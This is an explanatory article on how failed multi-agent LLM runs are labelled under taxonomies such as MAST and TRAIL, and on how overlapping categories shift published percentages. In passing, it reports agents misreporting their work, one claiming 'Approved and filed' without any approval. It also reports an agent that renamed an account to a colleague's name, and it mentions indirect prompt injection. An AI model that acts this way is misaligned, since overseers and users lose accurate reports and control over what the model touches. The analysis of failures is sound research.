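# Why one failed multi-agent run fits several failure categories, and what that does to the percentages

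## Failed runs, failure categories and labels

A multi-agent language-model system is a program in which several agents work on one task by exchanging messages. Each agent is a large language model with its own instructions and, usually, tools it can call. ChatDev, for instance, imitates a small software company. Its agents play the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and together they write the program a user asks for. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator assigns work to a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent with a terminal.

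Multi-agent systems often fail, and researchers have drawn up taxonomies of the failures. A taxonomy is a fixed list of ways a team of agents can go wrong, grouped into broad categories such as bad specification, misunderstanding between agents and missed verification. Annotators (people or another language model) read the record of a failed run and assign entries from the list. The researchers then publish percentages, which developers can use to decide what to fix first.

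But one failed run often fits all of those categories. For example, a vague brief leads one agent to guess, a second agent builds on the guess, and a third approves the result without checking it. The annotators' rule determines whether that run counts toward one percentage or several, so a different rule can change the published percentages for the same runs.

### Runs and traces

A *run* is one attempt by a system at one task, and its written record is the *trace*. A trace typically holds, in order, the task, the messages between agents, and the tool calls and their results. Format and length vary by system. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each trace from start to finish. In their sample, the median trace had 33 steps for Magentic-One and 9 for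 CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent assembles a group of role-named experts. The researchers left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

A *label* assigns one type of failure to one run, or sometimes to one step or one agent. The evidence for it is the trace. A trace shows that the planner wrote to the coder before the coder wrote the program, but not what the coder would have written after a better message. To learn that, somebody would have to change the message and run the system again. An annotator who decides from the trace alone that one step *caused* the failure is therefore making a judgement about something the trace does not record.

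### The categories and modes of MAST

The main taxonomy here is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived it from 150 traces and then used a language model to annotate more than 1,600 traces from seven systems with it. They count a run as failed when the system does not achieve the task's intended objective. They classify what went wrong using 14 fine-grained *failure modes*, which they group into three *categories*.

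| Category | Failure mode | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or constraint of the task |
| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo work that they had already finished |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and falls back to an earlier state |
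| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when they should stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without good reason |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses where it should have asked |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that others need |
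| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another |
| Task verification | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place and passes something wrong |

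The first category was called "specification issues" in the second version of the paper, but is called "system design issues" in the third version and in the abstract for the NeurIPS conference.

The older name for mode 1.1 is easy to misread. The mode applies when an agent breaks a requirement, which can happen even when the specification is good. Wang and colleagues assigned it to 49 of their runs but traced only four failures to a brief that was defective from the start. On those figures, someone who took a high count in this category as a reason to write better briefs would be wrong about most of the runs.

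A failure mode can also occur in a run that succeeds. An agent may waste a minute repeating a step and still deliver the right answer. In a December post written with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that handle IT incidents. They separated fatal modes, such as not knowing when to stop, from benign ones, which can occur without making the run fail. In this literature, "failure" can therefore mean either that the run missed its objective or that a particular kind of bad behaviour occurred somewhere in the trace.

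### Exclusive and exhaustive categories

Categories are *mutually exclusive* when no case fits more than one of them, and *exhaustive* when every case fits at least one. The ABO blood groups are both. People whose red cells carry both the A and B antigens have their own group, AB, so they aren't counted in A or B. Percentages for such categories add up to 100, so if one rises, at least one other must fall.

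Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ stand for MAST's three failure categories. For each failed run, a variable is 1 if the run has at least one label in that category and 0 if it has none. The categories are exclusive if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ is at most 1 for every failed run, and exhaustive if the sum is at least 1 for every failed run. They are both exclusive and exhaustive only if the sum is always exactly 1.

The MAST data format allows a run to have any combination of failure modes, including none. Each trace has 14 separate fields, one per mode, and each field holds a 1 for yes, a 0 for no, or a blank where no annotation is available. Fourteen yes/no values allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different patterns, while a scheme with exactly one mode per run would allow 14. The three categories allow eight patterns instead of three. One released trace, from a ChatDev run on GPT-4o, has a yes for at least nine modes, with three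 in the first category, five in the second and one in the third. A language model made that annotation, so the high count may reflect a tendency to mark too many modes as much as a bad run.

Potato, a tool for human annotators, also allows several labels per run. Its documentation page, *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)*, sets up MAST as a multi-select list with the instruction "Tag every MAST failure mode this trace exhibits".

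Each of the 14 modes in MAST belongs to a single category, but a run can have several modes. Wang and colleagues assigned 2.9 modes per run on average, while Cemri and colleagues found 2.6 per trace for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. An average above one means that some runs have several modes, but it does not by itself show that those runs fit several categories. For example, a run with step repetition and a lost conversation history has two modes in the same category.

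Whether MAST is exhaustive is harder to judge. A failed run marked zero on all 14 modes would reveal a gap, but a run can also have several labels and still lack one for what made it fail. Wang and colleagues found such a case by chance. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the *harness*, the ordinary code that surrounds the models and calls them in turn, then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An annotator could still mark such a run for premature termination or missing verification, but none of the 14 modes covers a provider's filter. The count comes from a text search of the raw logs rather than someone's reading of them, so it is one of the firmer numbers in the study.

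Engineers used overlapping fault categories long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies the faults of computing systems from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises during development or use and whether it affects hardware or software. It identifies 31 likely combinations and gathers them into three "partially overlapping" groups: development faults, physical faults and interaction faults. A production defect in a chip is a development fault because of when it arises and a physical fault because of what it affects. Groups based on different viewpoints can overlap in this way even though the classes within each viewpoint are mutually exclusive.

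MAST's categories also mix viewpoints. Cemri and colleagues describe the first by the source of the failure, the agents' architecture and role definitions. They describe the second by where the failure arises during the run, in how agents communicate with each other or their environment, and the third by a task, quality control. A poorly defined role can lead to poor communication, and a poor check can then miss the problem. Such a run can be placed in all three categories without breaking any rule of classification.

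### Faults, errors and failures

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering Avižienis and colleagues were writing for, also has separate words for the stages by which a system goes wrong. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Identifying a fault therefore takes judgement, and two competent people can look at the same failure and name different faults.

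Wang and colleagues apply the terms to language-model agents almost unchanged. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure is a violation of the specification. But an agent's state includes plans, summaries and beliefs about what a web page showed, so a stored sentence can be an error because it is false, even if the text itself is intact.

One of the runs they describe shows the fault, the errors and the failure as separate stages. An agent in a simulated company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It renames the account it is using to "Alex Turner", sends the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reports that it is waiting for a reply. The fault is the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The errors include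 the altered user record and the agent's belief that Alex has received the question. The failure is that the run ends without the agent copying the repository or starting the server.

Not every error causes a failure. As Avižienis and colleagues point out, a later step may overwrite the erroneous part of the state, or the system may never need it. A fault can also be *dormant*, meaning present but yet to produce an error. And when one component fails, that failure may still be only an error in the larger system, because the user has not yet received anything wrong. In a team of agents, for example, a planner that sends a garbled message has failed at its own job, but the team has not failed, and a later agent could still correct the mistake.

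People can disagree even about whether a run failed. A system may follow its specification exactly and still disappoint the user, if the specification did not describe what the user needed. Avižienis and colleagues also count that as a failure, caused by a fault in the specification, and they accept that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

The *origin* is the point in a run where the fault that led to the failure entered. A *symptom* is a visible sign of failure in the trace, whatever caused it. In the Alex Turner run, the renaming is the origin and the long wait is the symptom. The two can be far apart. In 88 runs from Who&When, Wang and colleagues put the median origin 18% of the way through the run and the median distance from origin to symptom at 67% of the run's length. They place the symptom at the step that delivers the failing output, or at the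 end of the run. The positions come from Claude's reading of the runs under a written protocol, and the researchers had no figure for agreement among human annotators for comparison.

They treat MAST's modes as labels for symptoms, because a mode can describe a failure accurately without identifying where it began. They assigned mode 3.3, incorrect verification, to 44 runs. In all of them a checker approved something it should have rejected, but the trouble began with a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabricated fact or result in 16, a corrupted handoff between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective brief in 2.

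### An invented run

Suppose a team consists of a planner, a coder and a checker. A user wants the total of a shop's first-quarter invoices, excluding cancelled ones.

| Step | What happens | Stage | MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user gives the task to the planner | None | None |
| 2 | The planner asks the coder for the first-quarter total and leaves out the clause about cancelled invoices | Fault; origin | 2.4 Information withholding |
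| 3 | The coder notes a status column with unexplained letters and asks nobody what they mean | Error persists in the coder's version of the task | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification |
| 4 | The coder writes a script that adds up every row | Error spreads to the script | 1.1 Disobey task specification |
| 5 | The checker runs the script, sees that it does not crash, and approves it | Error goes undetected | 3.2 No or incomplete verification |
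| 6 | The system gives the user a total that is too high | Failure | None of its own |

This single run has one wrong answer but four labels, which cover all three categories. An annotator marks four of the 14 fields as 1 and the rest as 0, and can justify each 1 from the trace.

An annotator who may choose only one label has a harder decision. The planner's omission comes first, which is a reason to choose mode 2.4. But the coder could still have prevented the failure by asking a question at step 3, and so could the checker by testing properly at step 5. The checker's habit of testing only for crashes is also a fault, but it would have done no harm in this run if the planner had passed on the whole task, because the script would have been right.

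## Failure modes whose definitions overlap

The invoice run has four labels because the agents made four mistakes at four different steps. A run can also get two labels for a single act that fits two definitions. Both cases look the same in a dataset, with a 1 in the field for each label. But the double label results from how the failure modes are defined, so clearer definitions would remove it, while separate mistakes would still get separate labels.

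An annotator can tell the cases apart by identifying the passage in the trace that supports each label. In the invoice run, the planner's message at step 2 supports mode 2.4, and the checker's approval at step 5 supports mode 3.2. If two labels rest on the same passage, the definitions overlap. MAST's yes/no fields do not record these passages, but Cemri and colleagues' model annotator also gave reasons for its labels, so separating the two cases would require reading those reasons.

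### One model call with two labels

The comparison is easier in TRAIL, a public benchmark of agent traces, because its annotators attached every label to a *span*, which is one unit of activity, such as a model call or a tool call. They marked 841 errors in 148 traces, using more than 20 categories. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested their own diagnostic tool against these labels and found two categories that they consider equivalent. "Goal deviation", listed under planning and coordination errors, is defined as "The system deviated from the task or the subtask". "Instruction non-compliance", listed under reasoning errors, is defined as "Failed to perform the task provided and instead did something else".

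In one trace, an agent was supposed to get its data through a search agent but skipped the search and answered from the model's built-in knowledge. The annotations label that one model call as both goal deviation, with high impact, and instruction non-compliance, with medium impact. A count by branch would include one planning error and one reasoning error for the same decision not to search.

Every case of instruction non-compliance is also a goal deviation, because an agent that does something else instead of its task has deviated from the task. Some goal deviations are not instruction non-compliance, though, since an agent can stray from a subtask and still do the task. The notes for the two labels also differ slightly, as only the goal deviation note mentions that the agent made up its answer, which is arguably a second failure within the same call.

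This single example doesn't show how often the two labels coincide. Madvil and colleagues also had a practical reason to care about the overlap, since they had to translate their tool's findings into TRAIL's categories before they could score the tool.

Even labels attached to spans do not always reveal an overlap. In another trace that Madvil and colleagues describe, a model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Annotators marked the error on the tool call at steps 4 and 5, but on the model call at steps 6 and 7. If annotators can place the same mistake in either span, they can also label it in both, and it will look like two mistakes.

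### MAST's close pairs

Modes 1.1 (disobey task specification) and 2.3 (task derailment) can both fit the same wrong answer. Cemri and colleagues illustrate mode 2.3 with a maths problem about a concert. Courtney reported an audience of 48, Kelly said this was 20% too high, and the question is what Courtney reported. The agents answered 8, the amount of the overstatement. This also fits mode 1.1, because the task was to answer that question and the agents answered a different one.

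A run can fit one mode without the other. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a Wordle game without a fixed word bank, and the program still used a fixed list. That broke a requirement, but the agents hadn't derailed, because they were still making a Wordle game. An agent could also drift off task midway, then return and deliver everything the user asked for, which would be derailment without a broken requirement. The definitions overlap when the drift affects the final output. One wrong answer can then count toward two categories, since mode 1.1 is in the design category and mode 2.3 is in inter-agent misalignment.

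*LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for teams of agents, links both modes to indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in material it reads. The paper also links this type of failure to at least three other MAST modes. This is weaker evidence of overlap, because the same attack can produce different behaviour in different runs.

Modes 1.3 and 1.5 overlap in a different way. An annotator can see step repetition (1.3) but has to infer that an agent is unaware of termination conditions (1.5), often from repetition. In the example for mode 1.5, a maths problem about ribbon leaves out how much ribbon there is. The assistant correctly replies that nobody can solve it. A second agent tells it to continue, in identical words, at least three times, and the assistant keeps explaining that information is missing. Cemri and colleagues list only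 mode 1.5 for this example, although the repeated exchange also fits mode 1.3.

Again, each mode can occur without the other. An agent may repeat a search long before it should stop, or it may finish the task and then start on something new. In another maths example, the agents work out that a man spent $4,500 at a market, which is the answer, but then calculate how much money he has left and submit that instead. Cemri and colleagues list modes 2.3 and 3.2 for this run. Mode 1.5 would also fit, since the agents had the answer and did not stop.

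Modes 3.2 and 3.3 are the hardest pair to separate. Mode 3.2 is the full or partial omission of proper checking, and mode 3.3 is a failure to "adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions", so a check that is too thin fits both. One possible distinction is that mode 3.2 refers to outcomes and outputs while mode 3.3 refers to what happens "during the iterations", but the published examples do not follow it consistently. Cemri and colleagues illustrate mode 3.2 with a chess program by ChatDev, whose reviewers checked such things as whether the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess. Their example of mode 3.3 is a chess program by MetaGPT, another simulated software company, whose tests did not cover the movement restrictions of most pieces or the complete rules.

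If the annotator marks only one of 3.2 and 3.3, the verification total is the same either way. The choice still matters to a developer, who would add a check for 3.2 but repair an existing one for 3.3.

Annotators can agree closely even when the definitions of failure modes overlap. For example, two annotators who mark both 3.2 and 3.3 for every thin check agree perfectly. The high agreement in the final rounds of Cemri and colleagues' study, where three experts reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), therefore doesn't show that the definitions are distinct. The experts had also spent about ten hours resolving disagreements, and may have settled on conventions that someone who has only the definitions would not know.

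### Missing information

Modes 1.4, 2.4 and 2.5 can all look like one agent acting without a fact that the team had. Suppose a navigator finds the cause of a software bug and an editor then changes the wrong file. If the navigator never reported the cause, the mode is 2.4, information withholding. If the navigator reported it but the message dropped out of the editor's context, the mode is 1.4, loss of conversation history. If the message was still in the editor's context but the editor disregarded it, the mode is 2.5, ignored other agent's input.

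Cemri and colleagues discuss this case and argue that MAST needs fine-grained modes because similar surface behaviour can have different root causes. The argument is good for these three modes, because their definitions describe different events and each event calls for a different repair. It is weaker for modes 3.2 and 3.3, where a finer division does not give the annotator a different event to look for.

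Even for missing information, annotators can use the distinction only if the trace contains the right evidence. A log of messages shows what the navigator sent, but not necessarily what the harness still passed to the editor's model. In Cemri and colleagues' example of mode 1.4, an agent finds that a software library is missing and replaces it with another, then goes back to the missing one as if the replacement had never happened. The published excerpt shows this return, but the annotator has to infer any loss of context. Cemri and colleagues also acknowledge that an automated annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms, since some pairs of modes are moderately correlated.

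Three of their examples come from HyperAgent, a system for fixing software bugs, and involve nearly the same behaviour. In each, an agent called the Navigator thinks of a fix and does not pass it on to the Planner.

| Run | What the Navigator does | Modes listed |
|---|---|---|
| First bug in the Matplotlib library | Proposes a solution internally without telling the Planner | 1.2, 1.3, 2.1 |
| Second bug in the Matplotlib library | Thinks of possible solutions, which nobody asked it for, and does not report them | 1.2, 2.4 |
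| Bug in the Pylint tool | Finds the solution but tells the Planner other things | 2.6 |

Only the second example lists information withholding, although the definition fits all three. Some of the variation is understandable, because the first run contains other problems, including repeated steps, and a worked example need not list every mode in its run. But Cemri and colleagues refer to the same appendix for the examples they gave their model annotator. Those examples raised its agreement with the human experts from 0.58 to 0.77, so inconsistencies in them could carry over into the labels of more than 1,600 traces.

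### What the categories sort by

Part of the overlap arises because MAST's categories mix observed behavior with its causes. In mode 1.1, an annotator observes an agent breaking a requirement. Placing the mode under system design adds a claim about why the agent broke it.

Cemri and colleagues defend that claim. They accept that disobedience may look like a general weakness in following instructions, but they name three deeper causes: poorly designed roles and workflow, a poor user prompt, and the limits of the language model. They think a well-designed system should make up for much of the last two. As evidence, they report that better role descriptions raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with the same model and user prompts. This shows that design can prevent some failures, but not that bad design caused the failures marked 1.1, because a better design can also compensate for a weak model.

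Reasoning-action mismatch, mode 2.6, is categorized as inter-agent misalignment, but its definition compares one agent's reasoning with the same agent's actions. An agent can commit this failure alone, for example by concluding that it must not overwrite a file and then overwriting it. Of the six definitions in this category, only those of modes 2.4 and 2.5 mention other agents, and these two modes make up 2.75% of all labels, compared with 32.35% for the whole category. The category's remaining labels may still involve interaction between agents, since all of the traces come from multi-agent systems and a message from another agent can set off a derailment or a mismatch.

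*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, warns that comparisons between systems must account for how their agents communicate, because several modes in the misalignment category can occur only when agents exchange messages. For example, agents that never do so cannot ignore another agent's input, however badly the system works.

Moving a single mode to another category changes the category totals considerably. The published percentages for the 14 modes are shares of labels and add up to 100, apart from rounding. The first row below gives their totals by category, and each of the other rows gives the totals after moving one mode, with all labels unchanged.

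| Where the mode goes | Design | Misalignment | Verification | New single-agent category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 44.2% | 32.35% | 23.5% | None |
| 2.6 to design | 57.4% | 19.15% | 23.5% | None |
| 2.6 to verification | 44.2% | 19.15% | 36.7% | None |
| 2.6 to a new category | 44.2% | 19.15% | 23.5% | 13.2% |
| 1.1 to misalignment, beside 2.3 | 32.4% | 44.15% | 23.5% | None |

Mode 2.6 accounts for 13.2% of the labels, and moving it to any other category drops misalignment from second place to below verification. Moving mode 1.1 to misalignment instead, because it is so close to task derailment, makes misalignment the largest category and design the second largest. A developer who used the ranking to decide whether to work on role descriptions or communication would pick role descriptions in the first four rows and communication in the last. The same calculation can't be done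 for shares of runs, because the published percentages don't show which runs have a second label in the same category.

### How later taxonomies redraw the lines

*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, keeps MAST's three categories and adds two, one for failures of a single agent's ability, such as faulty arithmetic or following a distractor, and one for error propagation. A fixed rule assigns each failed action to a mode according to its error code, and any action that fails because of an earlier failure goes to error propagation. This avoids some double labels, but it also sorts failures by another criterion, whether they came first or followed from an earlier failure.

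Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reduced MAST to four categories for their study of 536 failed runs:

| New category | MAST modes it draws on |
|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | 1.1 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 1.3 and 1.5 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 2.2 and 2.3, extended to execution and context failures |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | 2.6 |

These categories are defined as symptoms visible in the trace rather than causes, and a run can have several. The old headings of design and misalignment are gone, so mode 2.6 no longer has to be placed under one of them. Verification has no category of its own. Modes 1.1 and 2.3 remain separate, so an agent that answers the wrong question may still fit both.

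Merging modes 1.3 and 1.5 leaves one label instead of two when an annotator would have marked both for the same loop. This can change the percentages, even though both modes were in MAST's design category. Suppose 100 labels are divided as in the published figures, and ten runs have both modes. The merger removes ten design labels, so the design category's share falls from 44.2% to about 38% (34.2 of the remaining 90 labels).

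The merged category was still hard to apply. Three annotators labelled the runs independently, and their agreement on repeated or stalled progress was only 0.37 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure for more than two annotators, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for the other three categories. Luan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the category's boundary, because a justified retry can look much like a pointless repetition. After the merger, annotators no longer have to choose between the two modes, but they still have to decide whether the behaviour is a failure at all.

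Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, divided the field differently. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and derived 20 failure modes in four categories. Then they matched each mode to its nearest equivalent in MAST. Seven had none. The other 13 went to nine MAST modes, and in four cases two new modes shared one old one:

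| MAST mode | New modes matched to it |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | Changing a constraint when delegating; following a private instruction against the evidence |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; asking an agent about the wrong material |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | Not drawing a conclusion from one's own records; claiming to have done something one did not do |
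| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Never rechecking another agent's claim; treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence |

The two modes matched to 2.6 are quite different. In one contract negotiation, a seller's agent accepted the buyer's first offer although its own files listed a term that would have earned more. In another, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no record of an approval. Shekkizhar and colleagues place the first kind of failure under verification and the second under conduct, whereas MAST's grouping would put both under communication.

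MAST treats information withholding (mode 2.4) as a failure because all of the agents are supposed to be working together. An agent negotiating for a client, however, is doing its job when it withholds the client's highest price, and would fail by revealing it. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore match mode 2.4 to the opposite failure, disclosing information that should have been withheld.

Their own list also has two overlapping modes, both matched to 3.2. The first is not rechecking another agent's claim, and the second is treating another agent's report as the evidence. An agent that does the second has also done the first, so the second is a special case of the first. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, so the first mode fits every run in which an agent relied on such a claim.

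They call their matches approximate, and a separate comparison suggests how approximate such matches can be. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) maps 65 types of failure to MAST's 14 modes. By that mapping, 63% of the failures collected from GitHub belong to types with no MAST equivalent, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The researchers then judged 50 failures individually and found that MAST had no mode for 39 of them, while the mapping by type had implied 33. The two methods gave the same answer for only 36 of the 50.

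## Marking every failure present

Under *multi-label coding*, an annotator marks every failure mode that occurs in a run. MAST's 14 yes/no fields are designed for this. Researchers still have to decide when a second label is justified, and their rules differ. The same run can get one label under a strict rule and four under a permissive one.

### From a trace to a set of labels

The annotator first chooses whether to label runs, steps or agents. If they label runs, a failure mode gets one mark per run however often it occurs, so a run with two repeated searches and a run with fifty both get a 1 for step repetition. If they label steps, fifty repetitions can produce fifty labels, and long runs tend to collect more labels than short ones. If they label agents, two agents that make the same mistake get one label each.

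The annotator then checks the unit for every mode, even after finding one that occurs. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead gave a single label to each of 30 failed runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A script checked in a fixed order whether the agent had seen the object it needed, picked it up, cleaned, heated or cooled it if the task required that, and put it in the right place. The first step the agent had missed determined the label. An agent that picked up a plate but neither washed it nor put it away would therefore be labelled only as having skipped the washing. This is reasonable when later stages depend on earlier ones, since an agent can't put away a plate it never picked up. MAST's modes have no such order, so an annotator who stopped at the first match would favour the modes at the top of the list.

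Each yes needs evidence from the trace. For a second set of failed runs, Jiang and colleagues required one line per label, quoting or paraphrasing the step that supports it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule to label bad habits in conversations between coding agents, such as unanswered questions and needless repetition. The language model doing the labelling had to supply at least two exact quotes and report nothing if the evidence was weak. Such a rule prevents false labels but misses some real failures. *CooperBench* also allowed at most one label per conversation, so a conversation with both an unanswered question and needless repetition counted once.

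It is harder to give evidence for something that did not happen. For example, no passage in a trace shows an agent failing to ask a question. The annotator has to find the point where the agent should have asked, then read on to make sure it never did.

Finally, the annotator records the full set of categories that apply. For each run, Luan and colleagues, whose four categories replace MAST's modes, recorded the full set, one primary category, the step where the failure appears and its type, a rationale, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. "High" confidence means that the trace directly supports the labels and no other reading fits comparably well. "Medium" means that another reading is plausible. "Low" means that the evidence does not yet support a defensible choice.

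Annotators find it harder to agree on a complete set than on a single label. In Luan and colleagues' study, two annotators chose the same primary category 90% of the time on average, but the same full set only 65% of the time. A full set takes four yes/no decisions, and average agreement on these ranged from 79% to 94%. If the disagreements were independent, two annotators would agree on all four about 57% of the time (0.939 × 0.792 × 0.862 × 0.884). The actual 65% is somewhat higher, so disagreements tended to cluster in the same runs. A full set in MAST takes 14 decisions. Even with 95% agreement on each, two annotators would choose the same full set only 49% of the time if their disagreements were independent.

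Somebody also has to combine the annotators' sets, most simply by keeping every label that anyone proposed. Luan and colleagues instead had a fourth annotator reread each trace and decide, who removed 69 labels, including 16 that all three of the others had assigned, and added 123 that none of them had. Of the additions, 86 were for repeated or stalled progress, the category on which the first three agreed least. The fourth annotator may have been wrong about some of these. Still, three people looking for only four kinds of failure apparently missed many, so a set meant to contain every failure present may well be incomplete.

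### When a run gets a second label

Jiang and colleagues set a causal condition for giving a run a second label. They applied it to 30 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email and shopping. Each run had a single agent, so no failure could come from agents misunderstanding each other. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the runs with seven types of error, including never fetching the necessary information, fetching it but overlooking it, and misreading the task. It could add a second label only if the second error made a "causally distinct" contribution to the failure, or if correcting just one of the errors would still leave the task failed. If one label fully accounted for the failure, the run got only that label.

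In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to delete a payment card across several applications. The agent deletes it in one and never looks in the others, which is a failure to fetch information. An annotator might also want to mark a misreading of the task, because the agent behaved as if the request concerned one application. Under the causal condition, the annotator would need evidence that the agent misunderstood the request as well as neglected to look.

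The instructions also advise the annotator to be conservative, because "most failed trajectories are well captured by a single label". The number of labels per run might otherwise have been good evidence for or against that claim, but a low number would partly reflect the advice. The annotator also picks a primary label, which is the root cause it would fix if it could fix only one, and the published chart of failure types uses only the primary labels.

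Khatua and colleagues instead count a failure as one of coordination only if the agents' conversation contains explicit evidence of it. If the only evidence is in the code or the error message, they count it as a failure of implementation. In their benchmark, two coding agents each add a feature to their own copy of the same program. Neither can see the other's copy, but they can exchange messages, and a script merges their work at the end. A failed run gets one primary symptom and any number of secondary ones from a list of ten, such as duplicated work, a broken promise or an unanswered question.

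In one of their cases, two agents were extending the same function in Jinja2, a library for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One of the new settings should have been off by default. The first agent wrote that it was off, and the second later reported that it was on, but neither noticed the contradiction. Judging from the code alone, the wrong default could be one agent's slip, but the messages show a failure of coordination, because each agent had a chance to correct the other.

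The rule counts doubtful cases as implementation failures, which keeps the coordination count down. It may also affect talkative and silent pairs differently, since each message gives the annotator another place to find evidence. But Khatua and colleagues do not always require a message. In their example of a hidden dependency between two changes, the agents sent no messages, and that silence is the evidence from the conversation. If silence counts as evidence, almost any conflict between agents that did not talk could count as a coordination failure.

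GPT-5 labelled the symptoms, and human experts who labelled 50 runs agreed with it on 48. The researchers labelled the causes by hand, also for 50 runs, because they thought causes required a deeper interpretation of what had happened between the agents. The shares of the three causes (42%, 32% and 26%) add up to 100%, whereas a run can have several symptoms.

Luan and colleagues restrict the labels to a single step. Annotators find the earliest step at which an error is both connected to the failure and correctable, then mark every category that the evidence there supports, so one step can receive several categories. They keep the labels at that step even if the same failure recurs or spreads later.

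The 536 runs have one labelled step each and 1,482 labels in total, an average of 2.77 per run out of a possible four. One act can fit several categories because they describe different aspects of the same behaviour. In one run, for example, an agent in Magentic-One stated a driving distance although its routing tool had returned nothing. An annotator could describe this as a missing result that the agent left unresolved, and also as a mismatch between what the agent did and what it claimed. The average therefore doesn't mean that agents made 2.77 separate mistakes per run.

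The primary category is the one with the best-supported signal for a repair at that step, and Luan and colleagues explicitly do not treat it as a unique root cause. Their repair experiment suggests that such labels can still be useful. They built a system that checks for the four kinds of symptom, rewinds the run to just before a suspicious step and continues with an instruction suited to the symptom. It repaired 20% of the failures, compared with 4% for an intervention at a random step. The system chose both the step and the instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

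*Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) labels a failed run with a set of pairs, each made up of an agent and a type of error that this agent committed and that contributed to the failure. With three agents and 14 types of error, there are 42 possible pairs. Unlike a list of modes for the whole run, the pairs show which agent made which type of error.

Their own model, a small neural network that represents the conversation as a graph, uses only part of this format. It labels each agent as clean or with a single error type. For three agents, that allows 15³ = 3,375 results, while the full format allows more than four trillion (2⁴²) sets of agent-error pairs. An agent that both withholds information and skips a check can get only one of the two labels. The labels in Who&When, which they use as a second test, are even narrower, with exactly one faulty agent per run.

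Their network was much better at identifying faulty agents than at classifying their errors. On AEGIS-Bench, a collection of artificially generated failures, it scored 74 for identifying the agent, 27 for the error type and 17 for the agent and error type together. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true labels the network finds, and 100 is perfect.

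The 14 error types that Li and colleagues use have the same numbers as MAST's modes but do not always mean the same thing. For example, their type 2.1 is "Repeat handled tasks", which is closer to MAST's mode 1.3, step repetition, than to its mode 2.1, conversation reset. Combining the two datasets by number would move some repetition from the design category to misalignment.

### The invoice run under different rules

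Suppose the coder in the invoice run makes one more mistake. Before adding up the rows, it loads the files for January and February but not March. This breaks the task specification too, since the user asked for the whole quarter.

| Rule | Labels in the original run | Labels with March also missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every mode, once per run | 4 (2.4, 2.2, 1.1, 3.2) | 4 (the same) |
| Every mode, once per step | 4 | 5 (1.1 twice) |
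| Every pair of agent and mode | 4 | 4 |
| One mode per agent | 3 | 3 |
| Only causally distinct contributions | 1 (2.4) | 2 (2.4, 1.1) |

The last row applies the ACCORD condition to MAST's modes. In the original run, the planner left out the clause about cancelled invoices, which led to the coder's error and the wrong total. When the coder also leaves out March, the run would fail even with a complete message from the planner, so this new mistake gets its own label.

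The permissive rule produces more labels, but the extra mistake does not raise the count because mode 1.1 was already marked 1. Under the strict rule, the count rises from one to two. The number of labels per run is therefore a poor measure of how much went wrong unless the reader knows which rule was used.

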